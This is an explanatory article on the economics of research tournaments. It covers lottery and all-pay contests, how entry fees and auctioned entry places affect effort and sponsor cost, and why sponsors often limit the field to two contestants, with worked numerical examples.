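# Entry fees and auctioned entry rights in research tournaments

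## Contests, effort and charges for entry

A research tournament is a competition in which a buyer, called the sponsor, announces a prize in advance and pays it for the best innovation delivered. The sponsor sets the rules and receives the winning innovation. A research tournament is a kind of contest, which economists define as a competition in which every participant loses what it spends, whether or not it wins. Lobbying and patent races are also contests. Effort here means what a contestant spends on research after entering.

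Research competitions date back to at least 1829, when the Liverpool and Manchester Railway offered £500 for a locomotive. George and Robert Stephenson won with the Rocket, which reached 46 km/h. In 1991 the US Air Force held a "fly-off" for its next fighter, and Lockheed won a production contract that observers then valued at more than $90 billion. Fullerton, Linster and colleagues (1999), in *Acquisition Reform*, describe both cases and call the US federal government the most prolific sponsor of research competitions.

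A sponsor can also charge contestants to take part. An entry fee is a fixed payment that does not depend on later effort. An entry auction sells a limited number of places to the highest bidders. Either charge may change who enters, how much each entrant spends on research, and how much they all spend in total. Proposals to license developers of frontier AI, the most capable AI systems, raise the same questions.

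### Why a buyer runs a tournament

A buyer of research usually cannot use the kind of contract available to a buyer of steel, which specifies the grade, quantity and price and lets the buyer sue if the steel is poor. Taylor (1995) explains in *Digging for Golden Carrots* that the sponsor cannot observe what goes into the research and a court cannot verify what comes out.

The second obstacle is that even when the buyer and the seller both observe the quality of an innovation, neither may be able to prove it to a third party, as in the model in *Innovation Contests with Entry Auction* (Giebe, 2010). A promise to pay more for a better design is then worthless, because the buyer can call a fine design mediocre and pay the lower price. A researcher who foresees this will not invest.

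Reimbursing costs instead of paying for results also works badly. Maurer and Scotchmer (2003), in *Procuring Knowledge*, point out that a laboratory's accounts show what it spent, which may be more than the work required. A sponsor who reimburses the bill may end up paying for a beach trip labelled as a conference. Laboratories also share buildings and staff among many projects, and no outsider can divide those costs correctly. Much research also fails, and the pharmaceutical industry's trade body estimated that fewer than one in five drug development efforts succeeds. A sponsor who pays only for successes therefore has to pay enough to cover the failures.

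A tournament avoids these problems because the sponsor promises only to pay a fixed sum to one of the contestants. A court can enforce that promise because it only has to check that the sponsor paid. Since the sponsor pays the same amount whoever wins, it has no reason to choose anything but the best entry. It also does not need to monitor the contestants' work. Fullerton and colleagues cite a 1992 estimate that oversight took about 40 percent of the US defence department's acquisition budget. That figure is old and measures the cost of oversight in general rather than what tournaments would save, but it explains why military buyers are interested in them.

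The promise has limits. If a court can measure something relevant, a sponsor may prefer to tie the prize to it. Maurer and Scotchmer report that Whirlpool won a competition in the 1990s for an efficient refrigerator but never received the money, because it sold 200,000 units and the rules required 250,000. Contestants may also find a better customer than the sponsor. John Wesley Hyatt developed celluloid after seeing an advertisement that offered $10,000 for a substitute for ivory in billiard balls, then patented it instead of claiming the prize. *Prizes and Lemons* (Ding and Wolfstetter, 2009) uses the case to show how a tournament can lose its best entries and keep the inferior ones. The standard theory rules out this problem by assuming that the innovation has value only for the sponsor, which is a much better assumption for a fighter aircraft than for a plastic.

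The reward need not be cash. Che, Iossa and Rey (2020), in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, study a buyer who must also get the idea built, at a cost that only the builders know. The best scheme in their model rewards the innovator mainly through the follow-on contract to build the idea, with a cash prize as a supplement. The arithmetic below applies to any reward worth the same amount, V, to every contestant.

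### The lottery contest

Predicting how much contestants will spend requires a rule that relates effort to the chance of winning. In a lottery contest, also called a Tullock contest after the economist Gordon Tullock, a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total effort. A firm that spends 30 against a rival's 20 wins with probability 30/50.

Research fits this rule better than one might expect. Fullerton and McAfee (*Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, 1996) treat each unit of effort as an independent draw from a common pool of possible innovations, most of them mediocre. If one firm makes 30 draws and the other 20, each of the 50 draws is equally likely to be the best, so the first firm has a 30 in 50 chance of winning. Giebe derives the same formula in the same way.

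Suppose now that n equal contestants compete for a prize worth V. One of them spends x, and each of the other n − 1 spends y. Its expected profit is

V · x / (x + (n − 1)y) − x.

It should raise x until one more unit of spending adds exactly one unit of expected winnings. Setting the derivative to zero gives

V · (n − 1)y / (x + (n − 1)y)² = 1.

Equal contestants in the same position choose the same effort, so x = y. The left side becomes V(n − 1)/(n²x), and therefore

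x = V(n − 1)/n².

This is an equilibrium, meaning that no contestant could gain by changing its own plan alone. Multiplying by n gives total effort of V(n − 1)/n. Each contestant wins with probability 1/n, so it expects V/n in winnings and keeps V/n − V(n − 1)/n² = V/n² as profit. Duffy, Matros and Valencia (2022), in *Contests with entry fees*, obtain the same effort from a more general model in which contestants also decide whether to enter. For a prize of 100 the formulas give:

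| Contestants | Effort of each | Total effort | Expected profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |

Each extra contestant lowers everyone's effort but raises the total. Economists call the share of the prize that contestants together use up in effort and fees "rent dissipation". Here it rises from 50 percent with two contestants to 80 percent with five, and it approaches 100 percent as the field grows. Going from two contestants to five cuts each contestant's effort by about a third and each contestant's profit by 84 percent. The fall in profit limits entry charges, because a contestant will pay no more to enter than the profit it expects.

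### The all-pay auction

In the lottery contest, the winner depends heavily on luck. In an all-pay auction, the contestant who makes the most effort is certain to win, and everyone's effort is spent whether they win or lose.

When two equal firms compete for a prize of 100, they can't both spend a fixed amount in equilibrium. If both planned to spend 40, either could spend 41 and be certain to win. The same is true of any common amount below 100. If both spent 100, each would lose 50 on average and would do better to spend nothing. In equilibrium, each firm instead picks its spending at random, with every amount between 0 and 100 equally likely. A firm that spends 30 then has a 30 percent chance of winning, so its expected winnings are 30 and it breaks even on average, as it would with any other amount it might choose.

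Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, worked out every equilibrium of this game. In all of them, equal contestants together spend V on average, whatever their number, and each expects zero profit. With three or more contestants there are many equilibria, including some in which a contestant stays out. In any one contest, however, two firms competing for 100 may together spend almost nothing or almost 200.

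The two forms belong to one family, in which the chance of winning depends on each contestant's effort raised to some power. A power of one gives the lottery contest, and as the power grows without limit the result approaches the all-pay auction. Luck alone does not protect contestants' profits, as Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026) show in *Search Contests*. Their contestants pay for one random draw at a time and decide after each whether to stop. Luck matters a lot in this game, yet if the number of draws has no limit, competition again uses up the entire prize. Suppose the prize is 100 and each draw costs 1. Two contestants each hold out for a result in the top 2 percent, which takes 50 draws on average, while five contestants each settle for the top 5 percent, which takes 20. Total spending averages 100 in both cases. Contestants keep a profit only when something, such as a deadline, limits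 the number of draws.

The form of the contest affects how much a sponsor can charge for entry. If three equal contestants compete for a prize of 100, a place in a lottery contest is worth 11.1 to each of them, while a place in an all-pay auction is worth nothing, so none of them would pay to enter the auction.

### Three things a sponsor may want

Writers on contests disagree about the best number of contestants partly because they pursue different goals. *Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests* (2025) lists a range of goals from earlier work, including total effort, the highest single effort and the number of participants. In research tournaments, the most important goals are to increase total effort, improve the best result and reduce the sponsor's spending.

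Maximizing total effort is the natural aim when all the work has value, as in a race meant to build up an industry's skills. A buyer who will use only one design cares instead about the best result. *Optimal Crowdsourcing Contests* (Chawla, Hartline and Sivan, 2011) adopts the second aim and counts the losers' effort as waste. It still finds that a contest can deliver at least half of what conventional procurement would for a broad class of skill distributions, and at least a quarter otherwise.

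Whether these two aims conflict depends on the form of the contest. They coincide in the lottery contest with independent draws, because the best of 50 draws is equally good on average whoever made them. In the all-pay auction, total effort averages 100 whatever the number of contestants, but the distributions that Baye and colleagues derived imply that the highest single effort averages 66.7 with two contestants, 60 with three and 55.6 with five, if they all use the same strategy. A sponsor who wants the best result would therefore choose two contestants, although the number would not matter to one interested in total effort. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (2025) also finds that two is best for a designer who draws up a shortlist from contestants of differing ability and wants the highest individual effort.

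Effort is money that contestants spend on research and the sponsor never receives, so the sponsor's own spending must be considered separately. Fullerton and McAfee fix the total effort that the sponsor wants and look for the cheapest way to get it, where the cost is the prize minus whatever contestants pay to enter. Much of the apparent saving from a larger field disappears once these entry payments are counted. Suppose the sponsor wants a total effort of 60 from equal contestants in a lottery contest. The formula for total effort gives a necessary prize of 120 with two contestants and only 75 with five. But if the sponsor can also charge each contestant its expected profit for entry, it collects a total of 60 from the two contestants and 15 from the five. The net cost is 60 either way.

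Duffy and colleagues consider another kind of sponsor, whose revenue is the sum of the entry fees and the contestants' spending. This assumption suits a contest in which the organiser keeps the bids, but it suits a research tournament less well, because effort and fee income are then different goods and the sponsor may value a unit of each very differently.

### Fixing the price or fixing the number

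A prize on its own gives the sponsor little control over entry. Maurer and Scotchmer imagine a $100 prize and two firms, one that can do the work for $60 and another that can do it for $70. If both enter, each expects to win $50 on average, which is less than its costs, so only one will enter. That firm may not be the cheaper one. In other cases, two firms enter when one would have been enough.

An entry fee fixes the price of taking part and lets the number of entrants adjust, while an entry auction does the reverse. The example is again a lottery contest for 100, with many equal firms that decide one after another whether to enter and can see how many are already in. Before any fee, each entrant expects to gain 11.1 if there are three entrants and 6.25 if there are four, so at a fee of 7 three firms enter and the fourth stays out. The sponsor could also get three entrants by auctioning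 three places. In a uniform-price auction, where all winners pay the highest losing bid, every firm would bid 11.1 and the winners would pay that amount.

A fixed fee and an auction produce different results when the sponsor misjudges how much the firms value winning. If winning is really worth 200 to them, perhaps because it brings later orders, a fee of 7 draws in five firms. If it is worth only 50, two enter. The auction admits three firms in either case, and only the price changes, rising to 22.2 or falling to 5.6. Giebe argues more generally that a sponsor needs considerable information to set the right fee, and that a mistake brings in too many or too few contestants, whereas in an auction the sponsor only has to decide how many to admit. That decision still requires some knowledge of the contest.

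In these simple models, neither charge changes what a given set of entrants spends on research. Duffy and colleagues subtract the fee from a contestant's profit as a constant, so it doesn't affect the contestant's best choice of effort. A firm that has paid 7 to enter will spend the same on research as one that has paid nothing, if they face the same rivals. The charges can affect research only by changing how many firms enter or which ones do.

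Sponsors can adjust the prize instead of charging for entry. In Ding and Wolfstetter's benchmark case, two identical firms each make a single draw at a cost c, and the sponsor sets the prize at 2c. Each firm then expects to break even, so there is no profit to collect through a fee. This works because each firm's effort is fixed at one draw. In a lottery contest, a smaller prize also reduces effort, while a fee can recover profit without reducing it.

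A buyer may also be unable to charge for entry. Che and Gale (2000), in *Optimal Design of Research Contests*, note that legal restrictions and the risk of bankrupting suppliers limit the fees a buyer can demand. The published version (Che and Gale, 2003) deals with buyers who cannot extract any payment up front. Contestants may still spend money to enter, even if none of it reaches the sponsor. Giebe suggests reading an ordinary shortlisting procedure as this kind of entry auction, in which firms "bid" by paying for a detailed proposal or a prototype and the buyer admits a few of them to the contest.

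## Why a sponsor limits the number of contestants

Of the fourteen contestants in the US refrigerator competition, only Frigidaire and the eventual winner, Whirlpool, went on to compete on the research itself. Keller's survey of innovation tournaments takes the case from Taylor. Turning away the other twelve looks wasteful, since any of them might have had the best idea.

Economists have given two main reasons for limiting the number of contestants. Taylor argued that a firm does less research when it faces more rivals, because it is less likely to win. Fullerton and McAfee argued that when some firms are better at research than others, a sponsor that can charge for entry usually pays least for a given amount of research by admitting only the best two. A correction published in 2026 has weakened Taylor's argument, and Fullerton and McAfee's depends on conditions that many real competitions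 do not meet.

### Taylor's tournament

In Taylor's model, the sponsor announces a prize, an entry fee and a deadline, and identical firms decide whether to pay the fee. Those that enter then have a fixed number of periods for research. In each period, a firm can pay for one random draw from a pool of possible innovations or stop. It cannot see what its rivals are doing or have found. At the deadline, each firm submits the best result it has drawn, and the best submission wins.

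Keller explains that a research tournament fixes the date and lets the quality vary, so a larger prize leads to a better innovation rather than an earlier one. In a patent race, by contrast, the first firm to reach a given standard wins, and nobody knows when that will happen.

Fullerton and colleagues summarise the best strategy as a stopping rule in which a firm keeps drawing until it has a result at least as good as some standard. The standard stays the same as the deadline approaches. A firm never loses its best result, and the benefit of another draw depends on how good that result is, so if another draw is not worth its cost today, it will not be worth it later.

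The standard is easy to work out for two firms. Let s be the chance that a single draw meets the standard, and let q be the chance that a firm uses up all its draws without meeting it. Suppose a firm holds a result exactly at the standard. If it stops there, it wins only if its rival never meets the standard. Another draw helps only if two things happen: the draw meets the standard, which has probability s, and the rival meets it too, which has probability 1 − q. The firm then goes from certain defeat to an even chance of winning. With a prize of V and a cost of c per draw, the firm is indifferent between stopping and continuing when

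V · s(1 − q)/2 = c.

With a prize of 100, a cost of 20 per draw and two periods, the solution is s = 0.52. Each firm stops after its first draw if the result is in the top 52 percent of possible results, and otherwise draws again. A firm has a 0.48 × 0.48, or 23 percent, chance of missing this standard twice. Each firm makes 1.48 draws on average and spends 29.6. Since it wins half the time, its expected profit is 50 − 29.6 = 20.4.

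Ozdenoren and Erkurt trace this profit to two cases. In the first, a firm meets the standard and its rival does not, which is worth 17.7 on average. In the second, neither firm meets the standard and the better result wins, which is worth another 2.7. In all other cases, the firm's expected winnings only cover the cost of its research. With many more periods, firms would rarely miss the standard, so the profit would shrink towards zero.

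### What an extra rival does to each firm

Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that adding contestants has two opposing effects on each researcher's effort, whereas Taylor concluded that effort always falls. A firm with many rivals will probably lose whatever it does, so it has less reason to pay for another draw. They call this the discouragement effect. Under the second, the selectivity effect, a firm with a profit to protect may search for something better, because a result that was good enough to stop with against one rival is less safe against two.

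Adding a third firm to the calculation shows both effects. A firm that holds a result exactly at the standard now wins only if both rivals miss it. If it draws again and meets the standard, it may have to beat one rival that has also met it, or two. Adding up these cases gives

V · s(1 − q)(1 + 2q)/3 = c.

For the same standard, another draw is worth more with three firms than with two if (1 + 2q)/3 is greater than 1/2, which means q is greater than 1/4. A third firm therefore makes the first two more selective if each had more than a one in four chance of running out of draws without meeting its standard. If that chance was smaller, the third firm discourages them.

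In practice this depends mainly on how expensive research is compared with the prize. With two periods, a third firm makes the others more selective whenever a draw costs less than 18.75 percent of the prize. With many periods, it does so if all the draws a firm is allowed would together cost less than about 52 percent of the prize. The table applies Ozdenoren and Erkurt's equilibrium condition to a prize of 100 and two periods, with expensive draws and then cheap ones.

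| Cost of a draw | Firms | Results good enough to stop | Average spending per firm | Expected profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | top 52% | 29.6 | 20.4 |
| 20 | 3 | top 53% | 29.3 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 4 | top 75% | 25.0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 2 | top 14.7% | 3.71 | 46.3 |
| 2 | 3 | top 11.1% | 3.78 | 29.6 |
| 2 | 4 | top 9.5% | 3.81 | 21.2 |

When draws are expensive, each extra firm lowers the standard, as Taylor said. When draws are cheap, the standard rises with each extra firm until there are about 14, and then starts to fall. Spending per firm changes little in this case because no firm can draw more than twice. Ozdenoren and Erkurt prove that for any deadline that allows at least two draws, the standard has a single peak as the number of firms grows. In some cases the peak comes at the smallest possible number of firms, so the standard only falls.

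The mistake was in Taylor's technical appendix. His derivative with respect to the number of contestants included the loss from sharing the prize among more firms, but left out the change in the results a firm has to beat. Ozdenoren and Erkurt report that Taylor found the same omission with Brookins and Usvitskiy in a June 2026 working paper, *The neglected encouragement effect in small-scale research tournaments*. That paper reaches the same correction in a version of the model with continuous research. In that version, the number of firms at which selectivity peaks falls as the tournament gets longer, so Taylor's original claim is a better guide to long tournaments than to short ones.

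The correction matters because some of the advice to keep the number of contestants small relied on the original claim. If a competition is short and each attempt costs little, as in a design contest with a few rounds of sketches, the sponsor need not worry that a third or fourth entrant will make the others give up. A sponsor who commissions prototypes that each cost a large part of the prize has more reason to worry.

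### Free entry and Taylor's fee

Taylor argued that a sponsor should restrict entry because each firm's effort falls as more firms enter. The conclusion is better supported than this argument for it. Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that whenever draws cost anything, enough entry lowers the standard, which falls towards zero as the total cost of one draw per firm approaches the value of the prize. In the low-cost case above, free entry would attract 49 firms. Each would stop after its first draw unless the result was in about the worst 2 percent, and together they would spend almost as much as the prize of 100.

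The expensive case shows how a fee can help. With a prize of 100 and free entry, four firms enter, because a fifth would only break even. They spend 99.9 on research in total, and their best result averages the 84.0th percentile of possible innovations. If the sponsor instead admits three firms, raises the prize to 170.5 and charges each firm 23.5 to enter, the larger prize makes the firms more selective, and each draws again unless its first result is in the top third. The three firms also spend 99.9 in total, and the sponsor's net cost is 99.9, the prize of 170.5 minus 70.6 in fees. But the best result now averages the 84.7th percentile.

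The improvement is small, but it comes at no extra cost to the sponsor. Four firms make many of their draws at the same time, so they can't use an early success to save money later. Three firms with a higher standard make more of their draws only after a disappointing first attempt. Limiting the field further would not help in this example. Two firms would have only four draws between them, and even if they used all four, the best result would average the 80th percentile.

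In this example, as in Taylor's model, the sponsor sets the fee equal to each firm's expected profit, so the firms just break even. The sponsor then in effect pays for the research and receives the innovation, so it gains most by choosing the prize and number of firms for which the innovation's value most exceeds its cost. Without a fee, raising the prize would also give the firms more profit, so the sponsor might settle for a smaller prize and less research than would be worthwhile.

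Fullerton and colleagues argued from this result that US military procurement officials should focus on the number of competitors and the length of the tournament, and stop monitoring how much work each firm does. Competition would then motivate the firms to work hard enough. The advice assumes that officials know enough about the cost of research to choose the number and length well.

Even a well-designed tournament does not produce exactly the quality the sponsor would want. Firms cannot see each other's results, so one may keep paying for draws after another has already found something excellent. It is also possible that every firm reaches the deadline with nothing good. Taylor's best design balances these two risks. Ozdenoren and Erkurt sum up his rule as "aim short", meaning that the sponsor should set a prize that leads firms to stop at a standard somewhat below the one that would be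 best if the sponsor could direct the research itself.

### How many identical firms are best

Ozdenoren and Erkurt also consider a sponsor that can set the best prize for each possible number of firms. They find that when firms can draw as often as they like, the sponsor should choose two, whatever the distribution of possible innovations.

A sponsor limits the number of contestants because, for the same budget, a few selective firms produce a better winning result than many less selective ones. In the previous section's example, two firms held out for a result in the top 2 percent and five settled for the top 5 percent, at the same total cost. The better of the two firms' results is on average two thirds of a percentage point below the best possible, while the best of the five firms' results is on average five sixths of a point below it. The five firms produce more acceptable results, but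 the sponsor uses only one of them, and the others were expensive to find.

A deadline can change the best number of firms because it limits how selective each firm can be. In the earlier example with expensive draws, three firms did better than two. More firms are especially useful when the distribution of innovation values is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few innovations are worth vastly more than the rest. In the most extreme cases, the expected value of the best result grows almost in proportion to the total number of draws. If each firm can make only ten draws, the sponsor can get more draws only by admitting more firms. Ozdenoren and Erkurt prove that for any number of firms, there is a tail heavy enough to make a larger field better.

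They illustrate the difference with Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that funded many COVID-19 vaccine candidates in parallel under great time pressure, and with CRISPR gene editing, which came from small groups with long time horizons. Neither example is evidence for the model, since neither was a tournament of the kind it describes. But the examples suggest that before limiting the field, a sponsor should ask how many attempts each team has time for and how much better an exceptional result would be than a good one.

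The same feature determines the prize. The sponsor should offer a larger prize if exceptional results become more valuable while the average stays the same. If every possible innovation becomes more valuable by the same amount, the best prize does not change, because the sponsor gains no more from additional searching than before.

The effect of adding a contestant also depends on how luck enters the model. Keller describes a tournament model by Zhou (2006) in which each firm's result is its effort plus a random element. In that model, an extra rival can lower a firm's spending, raise it or leave it the same, depending on how the random element is distributed. The section "When limiting entry backfires" covers models in which more contestants help.

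### Firms with unequal research costs

The firms in Taylor's model are identical, so it doesn't matter which ones the sponsor admits. In Fullerton and McAfee's 1999 article in the *Journal of Political Economy*, some firms can be better at research than others, and each firm chooses all its effort at once instead of deciding each period whether to continue.

Firm i pays c_i for each unit of effort, and chooses an amount of effort z_i. It also pays a fixed cost γ for taking part, which could be the cost of setting up a laboratory. Total effort is Z, and the firm wins with probability z_i/Z, as in any lottery contest. If the prize is P, the firm's expected profit before the fixed cost is

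P · z_i/Z − c_i · z_i.

The firm raises its effort until another unit adds as much to its expected winnings as it costs:

P(Z − z_i)/Z² = c_i.

Each of the m active firms has an equation like this one. Adding them up makes the left side P(m − 1)/Z, because the individual efforts sum to Z. Writing S for the sum of the firms' unit costs, c_1 + … + c_m, the result is

Z = P(m − 1)/S.

Putting this back into the equation for a single firm gives its share of total effort, which is also its chance of winning:

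z_i/Z = 1 − c_i(m − 1)/S.

The firm's profit before the fixed cost is the prize multiplied by the square of that share:

P · [1 − c_i(m − 1)/S]².

If every firm has a unit cost of 1, these formulas reduce to the ones for equal contestants in the previous section. When costs are unequal, expected profits differ much more than chances of winning. A firm that is twice as likely to win as another expects four times the profit.

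Fullerton and McAfee also show that some firms will do no research even if entry is free. If m firms do research and their unit costs sum to S, each firm's share is positive only if its unit cost is below S/(m − 1). For example, if two firms have unit costs of 1 and 1.2, a third will do research only if its unit cost is below 2.2, the sum of the other two. Fullerton and McAfee prove that for any group of firms there is exactly one equilibrium, in which the firms with the lowest costs do research and the rest do none.

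That result applies to firms already in the tournament. Each firm must first decide whether to pay the fixed cost, and free entry can let in some firms while others with lower costs stay out. Suppose that the prize is 100, the fixed cost is 25, and two firms with unit costs of 1.5 have already entered. Each expects to earn 25 before the fixed cost, so it just breaks even. A firm with a unit cost of 1 would also expect 25 if it joined as the third, so it has no reason to enter. Fullerton and McAfee show that with two entrants, the unit cost of a firm that stays out can be at most a third lower than an entrant's, as in this example. With three entrants, it can be at most a seventh lower. There is always an equilibrium in which the lowest-cost firms enter, but the sponsor cannot count on getting it.

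### The theorem that two are cheapest

Fullerton and McAfee then ask how much the sponsor must spend to get a fixed amount of total effort, Z. The sponsor can choose the prize and charge every firm it admits the same entry fee. The highest fee they will all pay is the weakest firm's expected profit.

Their theorem says that two contestants give the lowest net cost if

m · c_m/(c_1 + … + c_m)

does not fall as m rises, where c_1 is the lowest unit cost, c_2 the next lowest, and so on. The expression compares the unit cost of the last firm admitted with the average for all the firms admitted so far. The condition means that each additional firm must be at least as far above the average, in proportion, as the one before it.

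Calling this ratio Δ, the net cost with m firms is

Z · S · [2Δ − 1 − Δ²(m − 1)/m] + mγ.

If all the firms have the same unit cost c, Δ is always 1 and the formula reduces to Z · c + mγ. The number of firms then affects only the fixed costs, and two is best because fewer firms have to set up. The example in the previous section had no fixed costs, so the equal contestants cost the sponsor 60 whether there were two or five of them.

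The difference can be large when costs are unequal. For example, if three firms have unit costs of 1, 1.2 and 1.5, the ratio is 1.09 for two firms and 1.22 for three, so the condition holds. If the sponsor offers a prize of 100 and admits only the two best firms, total effort is 100/2.2 = 45.5. The stronger firm expects a profit of 29.8 and the weaker one 20.7. The sponsor can therefore charge each firm 20.7, reducing its net cost to 58.7.

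Three firms would produce the same total effort for a prize of 84.1. But the third firm expects to make only 3.0, so the sponsor cannot charge any of the three more than that. It collects 9.0 in total and pays 75.1 after fees. The table shows both cases and a third in which the prize stays at 100. All figures are rounded and leave out fixed costs.

| | Two firms, prize 100 | Three firms, prize 84.1 | Three firms, prize 100 |
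|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 45.5 | 45.5 | 54.1 |
| Research spending | 49.6 | 52.9 | 63.0 |
| Entry fee per firm | 20.7 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Profit left to firms after the fee | 9.1 | 22.1 | 26.3 |
| Sponsor's net cost | 58.7 | 75.1 | 89.3 |

With total effort at 45.5, the third firm adds 16.4 to the sponsor's net cost. Only 3.4 of this is extra research spending, because a less efficient firm now does some of the work. The other 13.0 is profit that the sponsor can no longer recover from the two stronger firms. The sponsor therefore benefits from excluding the third firm mainly because it can charge the other two a higher fee.

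Fixed costs strengthen the sponsor's reason to admit only two firms. If taking part costs each firm 5, the third firm expects to lose 2.0 even if the sponsor charges no entry fee. The sponsor would have to pay it to join and, because every firm gets the same terms, pay the other two as well.

### Where the theorem stops applying

The condition on costs can fail when one firm is far ahead of several similar followers. Suppose unit costs are 1, 2 and 2, and the sponsor wants a total effort of 30. The ratio falls from 1.33 with two firms to 1.2 with three. With two firms, the prize must be 90 and each firm pays a fee of 10, so the net cost is 70. With three, the prize is 75 and the fee is 3, so the net cost is 66. The leader makes a large profit against a single weak rival, and adding a second reduces that profit by more than it increases total spending on research. In an industry with one dominant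 firm and a group of followers, a sponsor might therefore save money by admitting more of the followers, unless their fixed costs were high.

The theorem also depends on the sponsor being able to charge for entry. In the example with unit costs of 1, 1.2 and 1.5, a sponsor that could not charge would pay the full prize, which is 100 with two firms and 84.1 with three, so it would prefer three. Che and Gale's 2003 article recommends two contestants without relying on fees, but it describes a different kind of research in which, as Ding and Wolfstetter point out, a firm's effort alone determines the value of its innovation and luck plays no part.

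A sponsor that misjudges the firms' costs may also set the fee too high. If it charges 25 in the example, the weaker firm stays out and there is no competition. Fullerton and McAfee therefore propose auctioning the places, as described in "Auctioning the places".

Outside procurement, the most important assumption is that the sponsor can adjust the prize. The theorem compares two firms competing for a prize of 100 with three firms competing for 84.1. If the prize stays at 100, adding a third firm raises total effort from 45.5 to 54.1 and total research spending from 49.6 to 63.0. The strongest firm still spends 24.8, the second firm cuts its spending from 24.8 to 22.8, and the third spends 15.3. Limiting the field to two would then reduce total effort by about a sixth.

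A sponsor that controls the prize can make up for the lower total effort by raising the prize. To get a total effort of 54.1 from the two best firms, it would raise the prize to 118.9 and charge each firm an entry fee of 24.6. Its net cost would be 69.8, compared with 89.3 for getting the same effort from three firms at a prize of 100. In this sense, two firms are best even for a sponsor that wants a lot of research, but only if it raises the prize when it limits the field.

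Many prizes are harder to change. In military competitions, the main reward is often the profit on a later production contract. Keller cites a study by Rogerson that estimated the prize implicit in such contracts for 12 major aerospace competitions between 1964 and 1977. A contract's value depends on how many aircraft the government eventually buys, which the officials running the competition may not control. When the reward comes from customers in a market, nobody sets it. An authority that limits entry in these cases should expect less total research, which it will welcome only if it wanted less.

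## What a flat fee does when contestants are equal

The sponsors in the previous section could choose the prize and the number of contestants as well as the fee. Many organisers instead offer a fixed prize, let anyone enter, and can only decide what to charge. Duffy and colleagues work out what happens in this case when all contestants are equal. Their model builds on one in Fu, Jiao and Lu's *Contests with endogenous entry* (2015).

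This is a lottery contest for a prize V with n potential contestants. Each decides whether to pay the fee, F, and at the same time how much to spend on research, without knowing how many others have paid. A sole entrant wins the prize however little it spent, and if nobody enters, the organiser keeps the prize.

### A fee that everyone pays

When all n contestants enter, each expects a profit of V/n² before paying the fee, so all will enter if the fee is no higher than that. For a prize of 100, this limit is 25 with two contestants, 11.1 with three and 1 with ten.

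A fee affects research only by changing who enters, so up to this limit it just moves profit from the contestants to the organiser.

The amount an organiser can collect from a flat fee shrinks as the number of contestants grows. Together, n contestants pay at most V/n, which is 50 with two contestants but only 10 with ten, because their efforts to win already use up most of the prize's value.

### Random entry above the limit

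Suppose two contestants face a fee of 40. If both were certain to enter, each would expect to lose 15. But if both were certain to stay out, either could pay 40, spend almost nothing on research and collect 100. In the only equilibrium where both behave alike, each enters with some probability between zero and one. That probability must make entering as good as staying out, so each contestant expects zero profit.

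An entrant has to choose its effort without knowing how many rivals it faces. Its best choice is the average of what it would spend against each possible number of rivals, weighted by how likely each number is. Its profit before the fee is then also an average. Against k rivals it would earn V/(k + 1)², so the entry probability p solves

V · [P₀/1² + P₁/2² + P₂/3² + … + Pₙ₋₁/n²] = F.

Here Pₖ = C(n − 1, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ is the probability that exactly k of the other n − 1 contestants enter, and C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to pick k of them. The left side falls steadily from V, when nobody else enters, to V/n², when everybody does. Every fee between these two values therefore gives exactly one entry probability. At a fee of V or more, nobody enters.

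With two contestants and a prize of 100, the equation becomes

100(1 − p) + 25p = F, so p = (100 − F)/75.

Each contestant enters with probability p and spends 25p on research if it does. At a fee of 40, p is 0.8, so an entrant spends 20. It has a 20 percent chance of being alone, in which case it wins for certain, and an 80 percent chance of facing a rival, in which case it wins half the time. Its expected winnings are 60, which exactly cover the fee and the research spending.

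| Fee | Chance that each enters | Effort per entrant | Expected total effort | Expected fee income | Effort plus fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 25 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 25 | 100% | 25 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 40 | 80% | 20 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
| 70 | 40% | 10 | 8 | 56 | 64 |

Raising the fee from 25 to 70 cuts expected research by 84 percent. Fewer contestants enter, and those that do spend less because each is more likely to be the only entrant.

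With three contestants, effort per entrant rises slightly at first as the entry probability falls. At a fee of 14.5, each enters with probability 0.9 and spends 22.5, compared with 22.2 if all three were certain to enter. An entrant may now face one rival instead of two, which is a reason to spend more, and at first this outweighs the small chance of facing nobody. Total effort still falls, from 66.7 to 60.8. For any number of contestants, total effort falls as the entry probability falls, because each extra entrant raises the total in a lottery contest.

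### The fee that raises the most revenue

Duffy and colleagues define the organiser's revenue as fees plus effort. Below the limit, raising the fee by 1 brings in another n without reducing effort, so revenue rises in a straight line:

V(n − 1)/n + nF.

When F = V/n², the contestants' fees and research spending add up to V, so rent dissipation is complete. With a prize of 100, two contestants together pay 50 in fees and spend 50 on research, and three together pay 33.3 and spend 66.7.

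Above the limit, revenue can only fall. Since entrants break even on average, what they pay in fees and effort must equal what they win. They win V unless nobody enters, so revenue is

V · [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ].

Revenue is highest at a fee of V/n², the highest fee at which every contestant is certain to enter. Above that, there is a chance that nobody enters, and revenue falls. With two contestants and a fee of 40, both stay out 4 percent of the time and revenue is 96. At a fee of 70, both stay out 36 percent of the time and revenue is 64.

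This result assumes the organiser has already given up the prize money. If the organiser can use an unclaimed prize for something else, then at a fee of 40 it takes in and pays out 96 on average. It breaks even at every fee from 25 up to 100, so its choice depends on how much it values the research. Suppose each unit of effort is worth 2 to a research sponsor. The sponsor's expected gain, after paying the prize, is 50 at a fee of 25, 32 at a fee of 40 and 8 at a fee of 70. The best fee is still 25, but now because it is the highest fee that does not reduce research.

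A sponsor interested only in fee income would charge more. With two contestants, fee income peaks at 66.7 when the fee is 50, but expected total effort is then only 22.2.

Charging too little and charging too much also have different effects. If the organiser of a two-person contest charges 15 instead of 25, it loses 20 in revenue. If it charges 35, it loses less than 2, since both contestants rarely stay out together. But total effort drops by a quarter, from 50 to 37.6. Higher fee income offsets most of that loss, so an organiser that watched only its revenue might not notice that it was getting less research.

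### When contestants can see who has entered

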